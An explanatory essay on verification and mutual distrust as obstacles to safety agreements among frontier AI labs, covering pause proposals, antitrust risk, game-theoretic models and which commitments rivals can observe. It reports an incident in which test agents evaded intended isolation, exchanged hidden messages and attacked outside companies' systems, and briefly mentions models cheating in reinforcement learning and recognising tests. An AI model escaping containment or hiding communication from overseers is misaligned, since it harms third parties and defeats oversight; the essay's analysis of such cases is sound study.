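# Verification and mutual distrust as obstacles to safety agreements among rival AI labs

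## What the labs have been asked to agree on, and why checking matters

A safety agreement between AI companies commits each of them to limit, delay or safeguard its work if the others do the same. In 2026 executives, employees and outside researchers all called for such agreements among the companies that build the most capable AI models. By early December, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), those companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, with no new law and no real enforcement behind it. Lawyers point to competition law as an obstacle, because it restricts deals in which rivals hold back their products. Even if the law allowed a safety agreement, could companies that compete for the same customers and cannot see into each other's data centres hold one another to it?

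### The companies and what they build

Five American companies come up repeatedly in these discussions: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (Grok) and Meta. People in the field call them frontier developers, or labs, because they train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Chinese developers are behind them but gaining with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

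A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. A developer produces it by running data through specialised chips and repeatedly adjusting the weights until the output is useful. The capacity to do this is called compute, and it consists mostly of chips, plus the data centres that house and power them. Anthropic calls compute "the most important ingredient" for developing frontier models.

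A training run is one continuous process of fitting a model. It usually begins with pretraining, in which the model gains its basic abilities from an enormous body of data; UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) calls this the most expensive and time-consuming stage. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, which sometimes includes cheating. All of this happens inside the company. Outsiders first see a model when its developer releases it, and they never see some models because developers keep them for internal research.

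Safeguards are measures that limit the harm a model can do. Some apply to public use, such as filters that block requests for help with a cyberattack. Others apply inside the company. Developers run models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that restrict what a model's actions can reach, and monitor the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They also control who can copy the weights, because anyone who steals them can run the model.

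### Four kinds of agreement

The proposals fall into four kinds: sharing information, keeping common safety standards, limiting release, and limiting development. The need to check on rivals rises in that order, because so does the harm an honest company would suffer if a rival quietly broke the deal.

A lab would lose very little if a rival broke an agreement to share information. Companies warn each other about attacks they have seen or dangerous behaviour that turned up in a test, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists information-sharing among its initiatives. If one member holds back, the others miss a warning but can still train and sell whatever they had planned.

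Common standards, under which each developer promises to run the same tests or maintain the same protections, are more expensive to keep. Sixteen companies made such promises voluntarily when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*. Testing takes staff, chips and weeks, and a company that skimps saves that time and can still claim to comply. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI's leaders asked for common industry standards in November because they did not want companies that test thoroughly to fall behind companies that rush. A written report may not show which companies have been thorough. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubted that anyone could specify a risk report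 that a determined company would find difficult to game.

A limit on release directly affects revenue. The law firm Holland & Knight gives the example of a capability checkpoint, which would require a developer to obtain specified safety certifications before deploying a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate. A company that cheats wins customers while an honest one waits. But the honest company already has a finished model, which it can sell once it learns that the agreement no longer holds. It loses a few months' business but can still compete.

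A limit on development puts that ability at stake. Holland & Knight list three things such an agreement might restrict: the amount of compute used in training, the nature and structure of training runs, and the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. The last is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its own successors. Anthropic imposed two such limits on itself in November. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, Business Standard reported. If five companies were bound by rules like these and one ignored them, the others would fall behind in what they can build. If AI really does speed up AI research, the cheat's lead could then grow by itself.

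Development limits also don't always clearly separate restricted work from permitted work. UA.News noted that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the six-week delay, which Amodei acknowledged would make up some of the lost time. So a rival would need to know what Anthropic was using its chips for, not just that they were in use.

Real proposals often combine these kinds of agreement. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone finds a fix. Testing is a standard and notification is information sharing, and neither demands much on its own. But in this scheme an industry-wide development pause depends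 on both, and a company could prevent the pause by hiding a failed test. In one version, a shared auditor runs the tests and triggers the pauses, so the developer doesn't decide whether to disclose a failure.

### How the question became practical

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all labs to stop training their largest models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the request, but no lab paused. In 2026 the labs themselves began calling for a pause. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner", a condition that Felstead puts at the centre of his analysis.

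On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the models were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says the company had been testing how well several models could hack, under reduced safeguards. It meant most of the agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) to stay isolated from one another, but they found a way to leave messages in a shared software store, reached the internet, and attacked outside companies' systems in search of help with test problems they were stuck on. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them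 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

For safety agreements, the dates matter more than the hacking. An agent left the first message on the message board on 12 May. A team inside OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know the board existed; their staff rebuilt the affected system, and the tests resumed. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, nearly ten weeks after the first message. On this account, OpenAI had not understood what was happening in its own systems and was not concealing anything. A competitor trying to check OpenAI's containment in June would have had to discover something that OpenAI's own leaders didn't know. OpenAI let outside investigators in afterwards. *Brief independent investigation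 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. OpenAI also acted on its own in delaying some of its reinforcement learning runs.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading labs published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The newsletter writer thezvi reproduced the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counted 1,224 signatures the next day. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international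 effort to develop those tools. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. SpaceXAI was notably absent. One tally from the first day had 546 names from Anthropic (close to a tenth of its staff), 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google.

The letter's signatories wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". According to the experts Nolan cites, the labs turned to Washington because no company can credibly slow down alone, and the labs want a neutral party to verify that a slowdown is happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

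On 12 September Amodei put forward a plan. Pacing, as Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, defines it, does not mean halting training. It means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models (to align a model is to make its goals match what its developers intend) and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He set out three steps:

1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for the others.
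2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support, possibly a waiver of antitrust restrictions.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

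Of the four kinds of agreement, the second step covers standards and development limits, so it includes those where undetected cheating would do the most harm. The first step is meant largely to make the second possible, and Amodei calls the first step the key to verifying any pacing commitment. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly supported the general direction the same day, but did not endorse any particular set of terms.

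### Why the lawyers worry

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few types outright, without hearing any justification, and an agreement between competitors to limit output is a textbook case. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause has the same form, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. A safety justification may not help, because in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let an association of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The features that would make a pause work (firm commitments, duties to notify, verification, consequences for cheating) would also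 prove to a court that an agreement exists. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins regards joint safety testing and the sharing of threat information as lawful, but sees the rule of reason as a fragile defence for a pact to slow innovation. Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that four paying subscribers sued those companies on 18 September, claiming that the executives' public exchange six days earlier was itself an illegal agreement.

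### Three explanations for the missing agreement

Legal risk is one reason the labs have not bound themselves to anything. Felstead argues that even if the verification problem were solved and the labs were comfortable with a coordinated pause, Anthropic's lawyers might still have good reason to advise against it. A company that joined one would face class actions and suits from state attorneys general whatever the federal authorities chose to do, and if it lost an antitrust case it would owe triple damages.

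Another explanation is that nobody can check whether the other labs comply. Felstead says the 2023 letter failed because no lab could be confident that the others would follow. This also fits Anthropic's June statement that it would expect to stop if it could verify that its competitors had stopped too.

The remaining explanation is that the companies don't want to slow down, or not by much. Amodei (2026) gives this some support in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the benefits he expects from AI and partly because authoritarian states might get there first. Money may be another reason. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November, according to UA.News, and Axios reported that a record one third of American wealth was tied to AI-linked stocks. Two former antitrust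 enforcers, Álvaro Bedoya and Jonathan Kanter, have also said that the companies need no antitrust exemption to work together on safety, which raises the question of why they haven't done more.

More than one of these explanations could be true, and different ones could apply to different companies, but they lead to different expectations. If legal risk is the obstacle, an antitrust waiver should produce signed agreements fairly quickly. If verification is the obstacle, a waiver would let the companies negotiate, but they would get stuck on who may inspect what. If the companies would rather not slow down, they might not sign even with both a waiver and inspectors.

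## Why fear of being cheated can stop an agreement that everyone wants

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), opens with this exchange and asks why coordination should be so hard if each firm would rather slow down with the others.

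Game theory offers two explanations, because two games fit what Hassabis and Amodei said. In both, two labs each decide whether to restrain their work or race, without knowing the other's decision. The payoffs below are made up for illustration, and a higher number is better for the lab.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs restrain themselves | 10 | 10 |
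| The lab races while its rival restrains itself | 15 | 8 |
| Both labs race | 6 | 6 |
| The lab restrains itself while its rival races | 2 | 2 |

In both columns, both labs prefer mutual restraint (10) to racing each other (6). The columns differ only in what a lab gets by cheating while its rival keeps its word.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by cheating whatever the other lab does. Racing earns it 15 instead of 10 if the rival holds back, and 6 instead of 2 if the rival races. So both race and get 6 each, although both would get 10 if they held back. Telling each lab the truth about the other doesn't help, because a lab that knows its rival is holding back still does better by racing.

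In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, a lab that races alone gets only 8, perhaps because it thinks the added danger outweighs the added sales. Each lab therefore wants to restrain itself as long as its rival does too. But a lab that restrains itself while its rival races gets 2, so it has to be fairly sure of the rival. If it thinks the rival will show restraint with probability q, restraint is worth 10q + 2(1 − q) and racing is worth 8q + 6(1 − q), so restraint is better when q is above two-thirds. Two labs that each trusted the other at 60% would both race, even though neither wanted to cheat.

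In the assurance game, verification only has to provide evidence. An inspector who raises each lab's confidence that the others will comply from 60% to 70% has solved the problem and needs no power to punish anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same inspector achieves nothing unless a report of cheating leads to a consequence, such as a fine or the other labs going back to racing, that leaves the cheater worse off than if it had complied.

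### Which game the labs are playing

Public statements don't show whether the labs are in an assurance game. Anthropic's June statement, that it expected to slow down if others verifiably did, fits one. But a company that planned to cheat would say the same thing, because it too gains when its rivals stop.

It doesn't help much to call the race a "collective action problem" either, as people in this debate often do. Felstead takes his definition of the term from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while all three worked at OpenAI. They deliberately loosened an older definition, in which each party does better by not cooperating "regardless of what others do", which is the prisoner's dilemma. In their definition, each party does better by not cooperating given what it expects the others to do, so the term covers both games.

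Whether fear of being cheated stops an agreement may depend on what the agreement restricts. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how AI models behave in strategic situations, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This is a classification rather than a finding, but it is plausible because a lab that keeps training while its rivals pause might take the whole market, whereas a lab that skips safety tests its rivals are running saves some weeks.

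The argument that labs face a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much each lab cares about being ahead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this with rival economies, where each one's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. An economy that pauses alone becomes less secure, so they all cut safety work to the minimum. This conclusion follows from the formula, which doesn't account for a disaster that hurts both sides.

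In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence. Racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, and the harm from catastrophe can exceed the value of winning. When the players consider that harm small, racing is the only stable outcome. The researchers call this world "Preemption", and it includes the prisoner's dilemma. When the players consider the harm greater, they can move into a "Trust" world, which is the assurance game. When they consider it very great, both pause whatever the other does. The same two rivals can therefore move from one game to another as they become more frightened, without any change in the technology or in what they can see of each other. The model has only two players, and they are states, so its thresholds don't carry over to five companies. But its results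 are still uncomfortable for the labs, because Preemption is most likely when the players are nearly level, and Amodei puts the American companies a few months apart.

In another kind of game, which game theorists call deadlock, nobody wants the agreement at all. A single round of the race described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is a deadlock, because two players who both take the unsafe option get 2 each, while two who both play safe get 1 each. Unsafe choices also build up a risk of losing everything at the end, and only this risk gives the players a reason to cooperate. Over the whole race, a player can expect 59 if both always play safe, and 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding that loss if neither ever does. Joint caution is therefore better only when the risk is above about 13%. Companies that thought the risk was lower than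 that would not want to slow down, and verifying what their rivals were doing would not change their minds.

### How fast the others must catch a cheat

Suppose the labs are in the harder game, the prisoner's dilemma. It still helps that they play it again every month. They can agree to restrain themselves until one of them catches another cheating, and then to race permanently, a rule game theorists call a grim trigger. Whether this works depends on how soon the others discover the cheating and how much each lab cares about the future.

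Write c for a lab's monthly payoff when both restrain themselves, d for its payoff while it cheats unseen, and n for its payoff when both race. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much next month counts compared with this one. Suppose the other lab catches each month's cheating with probability p. A month of cheating gains d − c. If the other lab catches it, the cheat loses c − n in every later month, and that stream of losses is worth δ(c − n)/(1 − δ) today. Restraint holds when p times this loss is at least as large as the gain:

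p ≥ (1 − δ)(d − c) / (δ(c − n))

In the first column of the table, c = 10, d = 15 and n = 6. A lab gains 5 from a month of cheating and, if exposed, loses 4 a month from then on. With δ at 0.95, these losses add up to 76, so the labs need to catch about 7% of breaches each month (5 divided by 76). With δ at 0.8, the losses add up to only 16, and the labs need to catch about 31%.

Now suppose discovery is certain but takes L months. The cheat earns d until then and n afterwards. Compare that with earning c throughout, and restraint holds when:

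δ^L ≥ (d − c) / (d − n)

In the example, the right-hand side is 5/9. The labs can tolerate a detection lag of up to about 11 months if δ is 0.95, but only about 2.6 months if δ is 0.8. For comparison, nearly ten weeks (about 2.3 months) passed before OpenAI traced its own agents in the Hugging Face case.

Detection at a random time deters cheating better than detection on a fixed date, because a cheating lab might be caught in the first month, when it has gained least and has most to lose. With δ at 0.95, discovery on a fixed date must come within 11 months to deter cheating, so an annual audit that never missed anything would be slightly too late. Unannounced inspections with a 7% chance of success each month would be enough, even though cheating would then last about 15 months on average.

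When the condition holds, the rule in effect turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each lab does best by doing what it expects its rival to do, whether that is following the rule or racing. Askell and colleagues make this point about repeated games in general. Even with good detection, then, the labs still need some trust at the start.

All this assumes that the evidence of cheating is clear and that no third lab is racing outside the deal. Real evidence is uncertain, and a false alarm under a grim trigger would end an agreement that everyone was keeping.

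### Why a race that may soon end is harder to police

Ordinary impatience barely lowers δ. An interest rate of 10% a year gives a monthly discount factor of about 0.99. Much lower values make sense only if the interaction might end before the next month, when cheating could be punished.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race of this sort. After every round from the fifth onwards, the race ends with probability 0.2. If a round were a month, the 0.8 chance of another round would be the δ of 0.8 above, and the race would last about five more months on average. A δ of 0.95 corresponds to about twenty months. In the paper's model, the leader also collects a prize when the race ends. This makes an agreement even harder to sustain, because when the end is near, a small lead gained by cheating may win the prize, which raises d.

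Some people expect recursive self-improvement to end the AI race by giving one company a lead that nobody can close. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that very fast progress could make responsible development more like a game that companies play only once, with no later rounds for retaliation. The agreement in the worked example fails well before the game shrinks to one round. If δ is below 5/9, a company gains more by cheating than by complying, even when the others discover every breach within a month.

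Recursive self-improvement also weakens the punishment. In the formulas so far, the cheat drops to 6 a month after exposure, the same as everyone else. But the cheat keeps whatever it built in secret. If that includes a model that speeds up work on the next one, the cheat may keep doing better than its rivals after they start racing again, earning, say, 9 a month instead of 6.

| Discount factor | Cheat's monthly payoff after exposure | Chance of detection needed each month | Longest workable lag |
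|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6 | 7% | 11 months |
| 0.95 | 9 | 26% | 3.6 months |
| 0.8 | 6 | 31% | 2.6 months |
| 0.8 | 9 | not achievable | under 1 month |

If the cheating lab earns 10 or more after exposure, no level of detection is enough to deter it, because being caught leaves it no worse off. The other labs would know what had happened, but racing would not help them. They would need a penalty that removed the cheating lab's lead, such as cutting off its chips or making it give up the model.

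A lot depends on how long leads last. Felstead reports that Anthropic conceded in its June essay that progress which looks exponential might level off. Askell and colleagues note that latecomers sometimes do better than pioneers because they can copy the pioneers' research without paying for it. If rivals can copy a secret advance within a few months, the old punishment remains mostly effective.

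*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how a firm can gain a lasting lead by cheating. Two firms each choose a speed from zero to a maximum, while safety research advances at a constant speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means moving exactly as fast as safety research. Each firm sees the other's progress only after a lag, and a firm that cheats by moving at maximum speed during the lag keeps the lead it gains. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed and the lag is six months, the cheating firm gains a permanent lead equal to three months of work at maximum speed.

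In this model, the effect of the lag on pacing depends on how dangerous racing is. If the risk is low compared with the profits, the firms cannot sustain pacing however quickly they see each other's work. In a middle range of risk, they can sustain it up to some maximum lag. If the risk is high enough, pacing can hold at any lag, because even a firm that could race unseen would rather not. The middle range is therefore the only one where verification determines whether pacing can hold, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help there by shortening the lag. Joint racing is also a stable outcome at every lag, so the firms may still race even with good monitoring.

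The model also gives some reason to believe a grim trigger's threat to punish cheating by racing, even when it comes from labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous. In the middle range, each firm does best by racing once it expects the other to race. But carrying out the punishment brings back the danger that the agreement was meant to prevent.

### Five conditions that favour cooperation

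Askell and colleagues used a table like the one above to identify five factors that make AI companies more likely to invest in safety when they would all prefer that everyone did. Each factor corresponds to a number in the invented example. High trust corresponds to the probability q. Shared upside means that cooperating together is worth more (a value above 10). Low exposure means that being cheated does less harm (a value above 2), and low advantage means that cheating gains the cheater less (a value below 15). Shared downside means that racing together is worse for everyone (a value below 6).

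Their list shows that much of the problem lies outside verification. Inspections mostly increase trust, and through it reduce exposure and advantage, because a lab that learns of a breach early loses less. Liability law makes cheating less attractive even if rivals never learn of it. Better evidence that AI is dangerous adds to the shared downside without requiring access to anyone's data centre. They also suggest that companies open up in small steps, so that no single step offers much reward for cheating.

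Their assumptions fit common standards better than a pause. In their model, a company cooperates by maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety while still competing in research and sales, which describes common standards fairly well. A pause also requires companies to give up some of that competition, so a company that complies has more to lose if a rival cheats, and the rival has more to gain. They also assume that being first brings at least a moderate benefit, which they admit may not exist.

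The paper acknowledges another simplification, which the events of 2026 have made more important. The companies in its model either cooperate or don't, and always on purpose. It notes that real companies might underinvest in safety without foreseeing the consequences, and that their rivals might not be able to tell whether they were keeping an agreement. If OpenAI had signed a containment agreement with a grim trigger, the message board that its leaders didn't know about would have ended it permanently. The paper mentions that some forgiveness can keep mistakes from spiraling into distrust, though forgiveness also reduces the penalty for real cheating.

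### When knowing more about rivals raises the danger

In the cases so far, better information has either helped or made no difference. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows that it can also do harm. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest score (capability minus safety) wins, and its safety level is the probability that the AI works and doesn't cause a disaster. How much a team minds losing depends on "enmity", which runs from 0, where it doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

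They compared three cases: teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams with maximum enmity, and capability ranging from 0 to 2 (so that it counts for up to twice as much as skipping every precaution), their formulas put the chance of disaster at zero when nobody knows anything, 33% when each team knows its own capability, and 42% when everything is public. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing has no such reason to cut them. With enmity at one half, the figures are zero, 19% and 23%.

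In this model, total ignorance is never more dangerous than private or public knowledge. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skipping precautions greatly increases speed.

The information in the model is about how capable each team is. The teams have made no agreement, so there is no compliance to check, and the result is not an argument against inspections. The authors also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. But the result does suggest that inspectors should be careful about what they pass on. An evaluator who tells rivals that a lab is keeping within its limits gives them a reason to keep within theirs. If the evaluator also tells them that the lab is three weeks behind, someone may decide to speed up.

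Later work has questioned the model's structure more than its arithmetic. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh point out that the model is static, meaning that each team chooses once and cannot respond to what a rival does. Roussel and colleagues found their Trust world only after they replaced the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing, and let a catastrophe count as worse than losing. They also report that other researchers, including Katzke and Futerman, describe races between states as a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because racing makes both war and loss of control more likely.

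Models of AI competition disagree about openness mostly because they differ on whether rivals can respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that revealing internal capabilities makes pacing easier to sustain, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found in 2013. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other, so a firm that cheats must expect its rivals to respond. Armstrong and colleagues' teams move only once, so they can use the knowledge that a rival is close only to judge how much they must risk to win.

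Even when firms can respond to each other, more openness doesn't always help at first. *Racing to Ruin* models firms that can stop for good but learn of each other's stop only after a delay. Each suspects that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. If the delay is long, both may race until disaster, because neither expects its own stop to lead the other to stop in time. Shortening the delay can create a new problem for firms with a middling level of trust. Each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so each would rather stop second, and an outcome in which both stop at once can become unstable. It becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough that neither firm gains by waiting.

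## Which commitments rivals can observe from outside

How soon a lab can catch a rival cheating depends mostly on what the two have agreed to restrict. A product launch is public within hours, but a lab may never learn that a competitor used an unreleased model to help design the next one. The table below gives rough estimates of how long detection would take for eleven things an agreement might restrict, assuming that no employee leaks information and no inspector has access.

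The last column matters because, when evidence of cheating is also consistent with honest conduct, a lab may punish a rival that kept its commitment or fail to punish one that broke it.

| Provision | What a rival can see | How late | Does an innocent explanation fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release dates | The launch, the price, who can buy | Same day | Rarely, except for small private trials |
| Published safety policies | The text and any changes to it | Same day if someone compares versions, otherwise months | Often: the company was clarifying its wording |
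| Behaviour of public models | Answers, refusals, results of the rival's own tests | Days or weeks after release | Often: a bug, or a different test |
| Data-centre construction and power | Buildings, permits, grid connections | Usually before the site opens | Easily: the site will serve customers |
| Chip purchases | Suppliers' totals and a few named contracts | Months | Easily: the chips will serve customers |
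| Start of pretraining | Nothing until a new model appears | Many months | Very easily: it was a small experiment |
| Reinforcement-learning compute | Nothing until a better model appears | Months | Very easily: the gain came from better methods |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Nothing, unless something goes wrong in public | Months, or never | Very easily: staff were testing for safety |
| Use of AI in AI research | The company's own figures | Months, or never | Very easily: it has more staff and chips |
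| Security of weights | A theft that becomes public | After the damage, if ever | Easily: thieves also rob careful companies |
| Safety staffing | Job adverts, online profiles, announcements | Weeks or months | Easily: job titles don't show the work |

### Products and published promises

Rivals can easily see whether a lab keeps to a release limit, because a lab has to sell a model openly to make much money from it. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A lab that broke a release limit to win those sales would have to offer the model publicly, where rivals would see it. It could still sell access to a few customers under a confidentiality agreement, but it would earn less.

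Rivals can learn very little from a release date about when a model was created. According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. During those four months, competitors could see that the public couldn't buy Mythos, but not what Anthropic was doing with it.

Anyone can read a published safety policy, but changes to it can go unnoticed. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes a promise Anthropic made in 2023 to define its fourth level of safety protections by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under the third level without having published everything it had promised to define. A spokesperson pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked. On that account, the change had been public for about seven months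 when Obsolete reported it. The promise's removal wasn't clear from the main version history, and readers had to open a linked document showing the edits. A rival may also not know which document a company really follows. Anthropic, as thezvi points out, wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53, a Californian AI law, alongside its own policy.

Rivals can test each other's public models directly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. Nothing technical stops a lab from doing this uninvited, as a paying customer. Such tests can show whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but not how long its developer tested it or how well the developer contains the copies it runs internally. The tests may also become less reliable. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki expects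 models to get better at recognising when they are being tested.

### Buildings and chips

A large data centre takes a year or more to build, needs permits and a grid connection, and shows up in satellite photographs. Rivals therefore tend to know about new capacity before anyone can use it. They could fairly easily monitor a cap on the total size of a company's data centres, though rented computers would complicate the count.

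Anthropic rents much of its compute, but the public record of these deals is incomplete. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors examined the suppliers' filings. The two largest deals, with Google (reportedly for up to a million chips) and Amazon (reportedly worth nearly $100 billion), appear only within larger totals, while a smaller deal with SpaceX is listed by name at $1.25 billion a month. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which estimated Anthropic's finances before the company published its own, described a contract in a competitor's filing as Anthropic's largest known one. An outsider who ranked suppliers by the visible figures could easily have got the order wrong.

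The figures also go out of date. By October the SpaceX arrangements had grown to about $3.1 billion a month, payable once all the capacity arrived, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). SpaceX has its own AI unit, so one frontier developer is renting chips to another. Google also rents chips to Anthropic and owns shares in it. Both suppliers know how much capacity they have delivered, so they have a better view of Anthropic than OpenAI or Meta does.

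Even a supplier's accounts wouldn't show whether a lab had paused training. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic has committed about $250 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". Its payments would look the same whether or not it was training a new model. A lab with such commitments also has good reason to keep using its chips during a pause, to serve customers or run smaller experiments. Distinguishing these uses from training a new model requires technical monitoring of the chips.

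### Work that stays inside the company

Pretraining starts without any public event. Once the model is released, a rival could ask it about recent news to estimate when its training data ended, and use that date to estimate when pretraining began. But the estimate might be wrong by months, because developers can collect data long before pretraining starts and train the model on newer facts after pretraining ends.

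It is even harder for rivals to tell when a lab did reinforcement learning, because the lab can do it in many separate runs on models it already has. A rival can see that the released model has become better at mathematics, but can't tell whether the lab used ten times the compute or found a better way to score the model's attempts.

Outsiders usually learn from the developer that it is using unreleased models internally. The Hugging Face attack was an exception, though even then the victim couldn't tell whose agents had attacked it.

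Anthropic publishes its own index of AI use in AI research, on which Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. There is also one outside measurement. Tech Trenches reports that METR spent 12 August to 29 October inside Anthropic and concluded that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with around 80% of the speed-up due to Anthropic's use of AI. Even with eleven weeks of access, METR could only narrow its estimate to between 1.3 and 3 times the earlier rate, and a competitor looking only at launches would know much less.

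Claims about security are hard to interpret even when they are true. Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A number that high could mean that a company is unusually careful or that its systems were unusually vulnerable. Amodei said it was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. Anthropic can't publish the details that would settle the question because they would also help thieves.

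Mathur also reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related projects, and is now moving more than 100 others, about 2% of the roughly 5,300 people it employed at the end of September. A rival might notice some changed job titles, but would find it much harder to tell whether someone who used to improve training tasks and now makes them safer is doing very different work.

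### What an outsider could confirm about Anthropic's delay

Amodei's November essay proposes legislation and describes steps that Anthropic took on its own. The law would be built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to make future ones more capable. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, which Amodei said it might lengthen. Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if its safety work isn't good enough by January.

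Anthropic took these steps alone, so no rival had to trust it. But if five labs signed a treaty with the same terms, each would want to know whether the others had waited.

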